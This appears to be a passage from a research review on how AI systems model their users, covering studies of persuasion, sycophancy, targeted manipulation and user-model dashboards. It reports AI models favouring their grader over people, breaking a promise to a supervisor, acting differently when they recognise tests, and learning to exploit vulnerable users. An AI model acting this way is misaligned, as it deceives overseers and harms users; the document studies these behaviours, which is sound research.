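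In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for a related tendency in four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. During such a run, an automatic grader scores the model's work. They wanted to know whether the model was trying to do what people wanted or what the grader would reward. Both aims usually lead to the same behaviour, because graders mostly reward what people want.

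To separate them, they trained copies of each version on invented documents. One copy might learn that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones, while another learned the reverse. The researchers then compared how often the two copies used single quotation marks:

gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour was larger in later versions, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gaps changed much less. (For these averages, the researchers used log-odds instead of simple rates, so that features that were already very common or very rare could still show a change.)

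In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it then needed to finish its task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing and the leadership wanted honesty, and 24% of the time if it had learned the opposite. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

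This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to put its grader ahead of the people it is supposed to work for. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the increase was unclear in some of the tests. The grader was a program, and the experiments did not measure whether the model manipulated anyone. But if a company scored the coding agent by the engineer's ratings, she would be part of the grader. An agent with this tendency would then use its model of her to get good ratings rather than to get her a working release.

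Such an agent would also be hard to catch. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised they were being tested and chose what users wanted because they expected the test to reward that.

### Whether understanding the AI protects people

Mutual modelling might itself protect the person from manipulation, because she learns about the AI too. Susser and colleagues give a good reason to expect this. Once someone knows that another party is trying to influence her, she can weigh that fact like any other and regain control of the decision. If the engineer knows that the company earns more from the faster server, she can discount what the agent tells her about slow tests.

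General knowledge of this kind does little to protect her in a particular case. She may know that the agent can time its messages without knowing whether it timed this one. She also doesn't see the two messages it rejected. In the cover-letter experiment, understanding the assistant better did not help people catch its errors. Carroll and colleagues add that even the designers of such systems don't fully understand them.

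Awareness of an influence can also change whether it counts as manipulation without changing the result. An engineer who recognises the 11 p.m. message as a sales tactic is no longer being manipulated by Susser and colleagues' definition, but she may still buy the server if she is tired and worried enough.

The agent can also adapt to what she knows. If its second-order model is accurate, it can identify the tactics she watches for and choose others. Her understanding protects her only as long as it keeps up with these changes, which may be difficult if the agent has records of every session and she is busy finishing a release.

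Help during the conversation may work better than general knowledge. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an interface that discloses manipulative tactics to users, and uses shifts in their beliefs to judge whether this protects them. Other checks don't rely on the user. An auditor could give the agent two profiles that differ only in how tired the engineer is, and see whether it tries harder to sell her the faster server when she is tired.

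## Whether knowing the user makes AI more persuasive or exploitative

In the example of the 11 p.m. sales message, the engineer's profile made the coding agent far more persuasive, but the numbers were invented. Experiments have tested whether personal information makes an AI system more persuasive, whether AI systems persuade people by working out what they believe and want, and whether training can teach a system to single out the people it can exploit.

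### Does a profile help?

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people held ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each participant debated either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

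Compared with human opponents who had no profile, GPT-4 with a profile had 81.2% higher odds of producing greater agreement. Without a profile, its odds were 21.9% higher, which could be chance. The larger figure therefore combines the effect of debating GPT-4 with the effect of the profile. To isolate the profile, one has to compare the two versions of GPT-4:

1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.487

The profile raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues fixed a calculation error and withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026).

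Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a much larger test, in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. They gave models personal information by putting the person's initial opinion and reasons into the instructions, training models on conversations that included such details, or using a second model to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person. This added an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points. No method added more than one point in any of the studies.

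Other changes made more difference:

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Training with ten times the computing power (estimate) | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o of the same size | 3.50 |

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, so the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. The tasks also differed. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Knowing the audience may help more when a persuader has so little space and must choose its argument carefully, since a page of arguments may include the right one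 anyway. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Even a model without a profile can read what the person types, so neither experiment compared a system that knew the person with one that knew nothing about them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. Some of that advantage may come from adapting to the person, and some from having more time to argue. The 0.43 points measure only what a profile adds to a conversation.

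### When tailoring fails

Tailoring can look effective when a study lacks a proper comparison. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes political experiments by Lin and colleagues in which personalisation appeared to be the most effective strategy. Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between tailored and untailored answers once they added a control group that received untailored ones.

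In their own experiment, Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people to decide on a budget for a fictional city's flood barriers. Participants first read experts' advice to approve it, then talked to a GPT-5.4 assistant that argued against the experts. Some versions of the assistant related their points to the participant's job or hobbies, some used praise and emojis, some did both, and a plain version did neither. The plain version was the most persuasive. Tailoring or warmth alone reduced persuasion, while the two together were about as persuasive as the plain version. In every group, most people who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, and neither feature detectably changed how often people followed the assistant.

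Every assistant used the same arguments, so this was a test of presentation. The tailored assistants also told participants that they were drawing on their background, which may have seemed artificial. A system might be more persuasive if it used a profile to choose a different argument and didn't mention the profile.

Tailoring a message to its reader sometimes makes it more persuasive, if the profile is correct. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. In the second study of *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised charity appeals did better than generic ones, but appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse. If, for example, a correct guess adds two points and a wrong one subtracts three, profiling helps on average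 only when more than 60% of guesses are right. A system that infers someone's background from their hobbies may not be that accurate.

These studies used fairly stable facts about people, such as their politics, personality or work. None tested whether a system becomes more persuasive when it knows that someone is tired, frightened or short of time. They are therefore better evidence about political targeting than about whether AI can exploit these temporary states.

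### Persuasion by volume

If personal information adds so little, something else must make AI systems persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who helped choose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The AI models, told to persuade by providing information, still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. This advantage is larger than in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pooled earlier comparisons and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders.

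The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied almost immediately, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

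The limit changed several things at once, so the number of claims may not have been responsible. But there was little sign that attention to the individual worked better. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones.

Accuracy did not seem to affect persuasion much either. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. In the 2025 experiments, telling one version of GPT-4o to argue with facts reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.

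Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

### A game that requires finding out

Someone's age and politics are a rough guide to what will persuade them, but it is more useful to know which facts they lack and what they want from the choice they face. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game called MindGames to test whether a persuader can find these things out and use them.

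A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal may raise, lower or leave unchanged each of three things, such as the safety of AI systems, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target does not know four of them. The persuader may leave out facts but cannot make false statements.

Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, and the target likes safety, speed and trust equally. The target knows that C raises speed. It doesn't know that A raises speed, that C lowers safety, or that B raises both speed and trust. The other effects are zero. Adding a point for each known rise and subtracting one for each known fall gives the target's scores:

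| Proposal | At first | After learning the facts about A and C | After learning all four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The persuader wins by revealing the facts about A and C and withholding those about B. The target chooses C if it learns nothing and B if it learns everything. If the persuader only praises A, A ties with C and the programmed target stays with C, its first choice. The game therefore rewards steering someone away from the option they would choose if fully informed.

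Guessing rarely works. Of the nine facts, two are needed, two ruin the attempt and five make no difference. If a persuader reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The part in brackets is the chance of then including both useful ones. The result peaks at 7.5% with six facts.

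In one condition, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, while in the other this information was hidden and the persuader had to ask for it. The 2025 paper found that when the information was visible, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of games and people won 22%. When it was hidden, people did 11 percentage points better than o1-preview. The researchers also tested DeepSeek's R1, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, and concluded that all the models struggled with the hidden version.

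*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a newer OpenAI model, o3, and then replaced the programmed target with people. Some played a role with assigned values, while others acted on their own values. The table shows how often each persuader won.

| Target | What it knew and valued | Human persuader | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
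| Program | Visible | 22% | 65% |
| Program | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| People with assigned values | Visible | 35% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| People with their own values | Visible | 54% | 94% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% |

When the program was its target, o3 used information well if it was provided, but did no better than chance when it had to ask for it. In the hidden games, people asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts on average, while o3 asked 4.7 and revealed 5.3. This made o3 more likely to reveal a fact that ruined its case.

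o3 won about half of its hidden games against people even when it asked almost no questions (0.4 per game when the targets had assigned values). Moore and colleagues calculated that the same messages would have persuaded the program in only 2% of those games. People often volunteered what they knew or wanted. They may also have given way when they had nothing to lose from the persuader's choice, or responded to rhetoric. In one game, o3 challenged the target's values instead of supplying a missing fact, arguing that strict safety controls often hide problems.

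This is good evidence that an AI system can persuade people without carefully working out what they think, but weaker evidence that o3 cannot work out what they think. The program was an unusually unhelpful partner that answered direct questions but volunteered nothing. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 may have failed because of limits in planning or memory, or because of errors in the software that classified its messages.

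The results from games with human targets are also less certain than they appear in the table. Moore and colleagues kept only 184 of 413 games in one experiment and 146 of 422 in the other, excluding many because the target's first choice did not match the assigned or stated values. The 94% figure comes from 18 games. o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only when the target's knowledge and values were visible.

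Even so, the rise from 43% to 94% suggests that information about the decision itself may help a persuader much more than demographic facts do. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers relaxed their exclusion criteria, so it needs testing in a larger study.

Persuasion did not necessarily harm the targets. Among people with assigned values, 19% made a choice that served those values better than the program's choice would have, and virtually none made a worse one. However, this compares their choices with the program's, not with what a fully informed person would have chosen.

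### Changing beliefs by acting

An agent can also change what someone believes without arguing. If the coding agent leaves a failed test out of its report, the engineer may conclude that every test passed. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested this ability with a reversed version of the Sally-Anne story. They told a model to make Sally believe the marble was in a particular place, rather than asking it where she would look. The model could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms to control what each one saw.

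Six models and 40 people were given a set of 600 tasks. Some tasks involved nested beliefs, such as making one character believe that another held a false belief. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to outperform the people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed about as well as the people. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse, and two older Claude models failed almost every task that involved a false belief.

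Slater and colleagues found that models created true beliefs more easily than false ones and called this a positive sign for alignment. This offers limited reassurance, because people also find false beliefs harder to create, and the gap was much smaller for GPT-5. The experiment also did not test whether a model that can create a false belief on request would ever try to do so unprompted.

GPT-5's success doesn't contradict o3's failure in the hidden version of MindGames. In Slater's tasks, the characters went wherever the model sent them and believed what they saw, so the model didn't need to ask them anything. Together, the results suggest that models are better at using information about someone's beliefs than at gathering it. But the results come from different models, and neither paper tested the newest ones available in late 2026, which may be better at asking.

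### Learning whom to exploit

Even if a profile adds little to persuasion on average, a system could use it to decide which users to exploit. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how training could produce this behaviour. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win approval from users played by other language models.

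In one setting, simulated users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or theft. Some gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them to give in, while the others preferred sound advice. Their background descriptions hinted at which group they belonged to, for example by calling them easily convinced or able to make decisions independently. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them, while it behaved properly with almost everyone else.

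A simple calculation shows why such a small minority can matter. Suppose that 100 users each approve of exactly one kind of answer:

| What the chatbot does | Approvals from 100 users |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2 |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 98 |
| Encourages the susceptible users and advises the rest | 100 |

A chatbot that cannot tell its users apart does best by giving everyone sound advice, but one that can recognise susceptible users can gain by harming them. An auditor who sampled a few conversations at random would probably miss the problem.

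The attempted remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another model filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The researchers simulated the users and wrote the signs of vulnerability into their descriptions, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in practice. The model is also long outdated. But the incentive doesn't depend on the model's size, and it is harder to dismiss given the later finding that versions of o3 increasingly sided with their grader.

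### Memory and flattery

Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, is a milder way for a system to exploit what it knows about them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied it using real conversations from 38 students, who asked a chatbot their ordinary questions for two weeks, an average of 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without a student's conversation history or a memory profile made from it. Another language model judged whether the replies were too agreeable.

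With a memory profile, agreeable replies increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout did not change significantly with a profile, but became 25% more agreeable with the full history. The newer GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either. Memory therefore doesn't have to make a model sycophantic, although it did so in several widely used ones.

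Some of the increase did not come from knowing the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9%, after invented conversations that contained no information about the student. A long conversation of any kind may make a model less likely to disagree.

The user model had a clearer effect on political explanations. Students rated how closely an AI's explanations reflected their own views. The explanations moved towards those views, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, only when the AI could accurately infer them from the conversations. Knowing the student better therefore made its answers more one-sided. Whether that counts as flattery depends on what the student wanted, since someone may reasonably ask for an explanation in terms they accept.

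The study measured the models' replies but not their effect on the students. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), looked at effects on people. The researchers assigned 992 participants to discuss relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire, and a third had no information from outside the current session.

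Over the five days, people changed their views of how competent and useful the chatbot was and how close they felt to it, mainly because they kept using it. Personalisation affected these views less, although it did affect how people sought advice and shared information. Without the third group, the researchers could have mistaken the effects of repeated use for effects of memory. The experiment was short and participants were paid to return, so it can't show whether memory makes people keep using a chatbot they would otherwise have left.

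Evidence that people benefit from user models needs the same scrutiny. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kirk and colleagues, in which people preferred replies from models trained on their individual preferences to both generic replies and replies personalised through instructions. They also cite a 2025 trial in which giving the AI access to earlier chats did not affect people's social and emotional health, but led them to see the AI more as a friend than a tool.

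A preference for personalised replies is weak evidence that they help, because people may also prefer flattery. The gains in *ToM-SWE* are more convincing because a coding agent cannot make a program pass its tests by agreeing with the user. Personal advice has no such test, so researchers would have to follow people long enough to learn whether the advice worked out, and compare them with people whose assistant had no memory of them.

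## Showing people the AI's model of them

The engineer can't tell whether her coding agent's memory of her improves its help or only leads it to flatter her, partly because she can't see most of what it has inferred. Some researchers think people should be able to see, correct and limit what an AI system believes about them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) cites earlier work that describes showing people these inferences as an ethical need, since a system may infer protected traits and a person would want to know about those inferences or change them.

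When Neplenbroek and colleagues asked models directly for their guesses about a user, the models hardly ever gave them. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, trained decoders to extract a model's beliefs about users from its internal activity, which worked better than asking directly. One of their examples is an assistant that infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces unfounded fears. That user would badly need to see the inference, but might not get it by asking.

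### Reading and changing four traits

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a working version of the proposal for LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, to display the model's estimate of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Because they lacked suitable conversations with labelled users, they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to generate 13,900 conversations, each with an imaginary user who had a given trait.

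They then trained linear probes to read these traits from the model's internal activations. At each layer of this model, the activations at one point in the text are a list of 5,120 numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀)

The function σ maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of 3 gives about 95%.

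For the "reading" probes, Chen and colleagues added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" to the conversation and used the activations at the end of that sentence. For the "control" probes, they used the activations at the end of the user's last message. On conversations held back from training, the best reading probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, and the control probes were right 91% to 96% of the time.

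To find out whether the model uses this information, they also tried steering, which means changing the activations while the model writes its answer. They pushed the activations in the direction given by a probe's weights, for example towards high or low socioeconomic status. For each trait they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The chatbot answered each question twice, with pushes in opposite directions, and GPT-4 had to match the answers to the pushes. It matched them correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions with the control probes and 80% to 93% with the reading probes. Guessing would give 50%.

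Steering could change factual claims as well as style. When asked how to get from Boston to Hawaii, the chatbot at first mentioned both direct and connecting flights. After steering towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. Someone who saw only the second answer would have no reason to suspect it depended on a guess about their income.

### Words or beliefs?

High probe accuracy is weak evidence that the chatbot has a user model, because the wording of the conversations may be enough to predict what the probe predicts. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this by training a classifier only on the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of letters, without using a language model.

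| Trait | Reading probe | Wording alone | Most common category | Steering with control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 25% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% | 50% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 97% | 33% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% | 33% | 97% |

A classifier using the conversations' wording predicted the traits about as well as the reading probes did, and slightly better than the control probes. It partly picked up the style of the model that had written the conversations. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on LLaMa2Chat's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% for the three traits he could test.

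Garg concludes that the published accuracies can neither establish nor rule out a user model. If the wording alone gives 98% accuracy, a probe can score at most two percentage points higher, which leaves little room to show that the chatbot has inferred anything more. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose in deeper layers, and took this as a sign that the probes detected more than the raw text. But deeper layers could just make the same cues easier for a linear probe to find.

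Viégas and Wattenberg (2024), two of Chen's co-authors, tried a more direct check in *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*. They compared "I have a Rolls-Royce car" with a sentence in which George says that his friend has one, varying the brand from Kia to Rolls-Royce. They report that the probe tracked the user's own status, not just the words. This is better evidence than accuracy on role-played conversations, because both sentences name the expensive car. But the test covers only one trait and one way of revealing it.

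Garg's objection also does not undermine the steering results, since he did not test whether the chatbot uses what the probes find. A word-counting classifier can predict that someone is poor, but it can't make the chatbot deny that there are direct flights, as steering can. The chatbot's internal state therefore contains something that affects its answers as a belief about the user would.

Steering doesn't show that the internal representation being changed is a belief about the user. It might make the chatbot write about cheap things whoever is reading. Chen and colleagues also steered the model strongly across ten layers and chose questions likely to be sensitive to steering, so their success rates don't show how much the chatbot's own guesses about users affect ordinary answers.

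In later research on real conversations, *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) found that probes for users' demographic traits beat both random guessing and always choosing the largest group, but only in some of the later layers. By Garg's argument, such probes should also have to beat a classifier that sees only the wording.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, 2026) asked three small open models multiple-choice questions about the user after each conversation and treated the answers as the model's beliefs. Probes trained on planted cues scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar cues, but only about 0.4 at recovering the beliefs the models formed in natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored around 0.7. Some of the drop may be because the first test measured what the cue stated, while the second measured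 what the model believed. Even so, a display trained on invented users could mislead real ones.

### Nineteen people see their profiles

Chen and colleagues built a dashboard called TalkTuner to display their probes' readings. Beside an ordinary chat window, it showed the current estimate for each of the four traits, with a confidence percentage. Each estimate started as "unknown". Users could also steer the model by fixing a trait at a chosen value, then have the model answer again.

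Nineteen people used the chatbot to choose an outfit for a birthday party, plan a trip and design an exercise programme. They did one task with the chat alone, one with the display, and one with both the display and controls. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. If errors in the three traits were independent, more than half of users would see at least one wrong entry (1 − 0.78³ ≈ 0.53). Averaged over all turns, the guesses were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

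A wrong entry on the dashboard could still be informative. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classified him as a woman. The entry was wrong about his gender but apparently matched the chatbot's model of him. To help explain a system's behaviour, a display has to show what the system acts on, so correcting the entry without changing the behaviour would make the display less useful.

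Nearly half the participants found biased answers, often by changing a trait to see what happened. One had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to low. Three people got longer or more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Finding bias often reduced participants' trust in the chatbot, while seeing a correct profile tended to increase it.

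Participants rated their wish to see the dashboard's user model at 6.1 out of 7 and their wish to use its controls at 6.0. Nearly all were students or researchers, and most had a background in science or technology. The study shows that such people can use a dashboard to find problems, but not how many problems they missed or whether they made better decisions.

### When the system explains itself

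A dashboard shows everyone the same few traits, but an AI system could adapt its explanation to what each person already understands. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model should help people understand it through conversation. The system would build a mental model of the person and use that model to help them form a better mental model of the system. Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, such as probes, which examine a model's internals without needing its cooperation.

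Suppose the engineer asks why her agent keeps rewriting code that retries failed payments. If the agent's model of her indicates that she understands payments but not concurrency, the agent can start with the example of a customer whose card is charged twice because two processes run at the same moment. It can then ask her to predict what it would do with similar code. A wrong prediction would show what to explain next. Without a model of her, the agent would have to guess what she knows or explain everything.

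Kim and colleagues also hope such teaching could pass on knowledge that no person has yet. They imagine a chess system that works out which positions a player understands, then sets puzzles that lead step by step to a concept new to human players.

The weakness is that the engineer depends on the good faith of the system she is trying to understand. The system could use its model of her to choose an explanation that would teach her, but also to choose a false one she would accept. An agent trained on users' ratings may also learn, without any plan to deceive her, to give explanations that people merely find satisfying.

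A cooperative system could also be wrong about itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* argues that people can't tell from conversation alone whether a model is introspecting or making things up. In its experiments, researchers inserted known concepts into models' activations and checked whether the models reported them. The models sometimes did, which suggests that their reports are somewhat informative but still need checking.

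Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may be the wrong tool for a deceptive model, and recommend inspective methods when safety is at stake. They argue that most current models are cooperative enough for people to learn from them. They also suggest "open-model surgery", in which researchers question a model while changing its internals. If researchers pushed the user model in Chen's chatbot towards low socioeconomic status, and the chatbot attributed the missing direct flights to the airlines, they would know that it had left out the real cause. An ordinary user can't do this check. She can test whether the explanation helps her predict what the agent does next, but a misleading explanation could pass that test until a case comes up in which it predicts the wrong action.

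### Predicting a personalised chatbot

People who design their own chatbots need to anticipate how they will behave before relying on them. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn tested an interface for this purpose with 80 people, who each wrote instructions for an emotional support chatbot. The interface showed the chatbot's predicted personality, not its model of the user.

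To make the predictions, they had Llama 3.2 3B answer the same questions under opposite instructions, such as to be empathetic or to be detached. The average difference between its activations under the two instructions gave a direction for empathy. They then measured how far a participant's own instructions moved the activations in that direction, and did the same for traits such as formality, toxicity and sycophancy.

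Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed. They expected more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the scores indicated. But these errors are measured against the interface's own scores, which are only a proxy for behaviour. In tests on artificial instructions, the intended level of a trait explained at least 73% of the variation in scores for empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for making things up.

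Roughly half of the participants saw the predictions as a chart before they talked to their chatbot. They rated the chart very helpful, at 6.0 out of 7. But they revised their instructions no more than the others, ended up with similar chatbots and felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. They also trusted the chatbot more afterwards, at 5.6 compared with 5.1 for the others.

If the chart caused that difference, it made people more trusting without any sign that their trust was better founded. The evidence that it did is not strong, because the change in trust from before to after the conversation did not differ significantly between the groups. The session was also short, and a harder design task might have given people more reason to use the predictions.

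### What each control protects against

The coding agent's company could show the engineer the agent's memory, let her edit her profile, limit what the agent may infer, or let outsiders audit how it treats different users. These measures address different dangers.

| Measure | What it helps with | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Visible memory | Wrong or outdated records, such as last week's deadline | Guesses that nobody wrote down |
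| Editable profile | Wrong guesses that she recognises | Correct entries that the agent uses against her |
| Limits on inference | Sensitive facts that could help the agent exploit her | Other clues to the same facts |
| Outside audit | Unequal treatment that no single user could notice | Users and situations unlike those tested |

Some products already let users see what the AI remembers. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT describes a summary of what the system remembers and a list of sources, such as a past chat or a connected email, that may appear under a personalised answer. The list may not include everything that shaped the answer. Users can correct or delete saved memories. They can also choose "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but doesn't delete the original source.

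Editing a model's internal state can have side effects, which makes it riskier than editing a written entry. When Holmov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B's belief about one trait, its answers about that trait changed 78% of the time, but its answers about the other 12 also changed 37% of the time on average. The engineer might correct the agent's belief about her experience and unknowingly change what it assumes about her income. Holmov and colleagues also found that a model's belief about the user's intentions affected whether it refused harmful requests. A company therefore has good reason not to let users edit every belief.

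Letting the engineer see or edit her profile would do little about the 11 p.m. sales message, because the profile would correctly record that she is tired. A rule against inferring tiredness would address the problem more directly, if developers could enforce it. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, found that removing the internal signal for a demographic cue often limited the cue's influence better than telling the model to ignore demographics. How well they could remove one trait's influence without disturbing others depended heavily on the model and the trait. An agent that no longer represented tiredness might still respond to the late hour and her typing mistakes.

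An audit can detect differences in how an AI system treats people that are too small or too well hidden for one user to notice. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities, supplied through the email address and memory file of a coding tool. When the user was a prominent AI figure, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said. A model that reviewed Claude's reasoning found explicit mention of who the user was in fewer than 1% of the main trials, so reading the reasoning would rarely reveal the difference. The effects were mostly small and not obviously harmful, but the results suggest that auditors who test only with invented users may miss how a system treats people it recognises.

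All of these measures reduce privacy somewhat. A display turns a passing guess into an explicit label that a company could store or sell, and a user who corrects the label supplies the true answer. Seven of Chen's 19 participants worried about privacy, and some feared targeted advertising. The company could reduce this risk by deleting the labels after each conversation and keeping them out of its sales systems.

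Seeing the profile can be unpleasant too. Five participants were uncomfortable that the chatbot had inferred their demographic traits. One pointed out that a poor person might dislike having to set their own status to "low". Another participant would still rather see and adjust the user model than have it operate invisibly. Keeping the display hidden until someone asks for it would suit both kinds of user, as long as people know it exists.

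An incomplete display may also falsely reassure people. Ten of Chen's participants linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of its user model, but a correct guess about someone's age is no evidence that its flight information is right. If the engineer sees that her job and preferences are recorded correctly, she may assume that nothing else affects how the agent treats her. Researchers could test for this by giving an assistant a harmful bias based on a trait that the display omits, then checking whether people with the display notice the bias less often than people without it.
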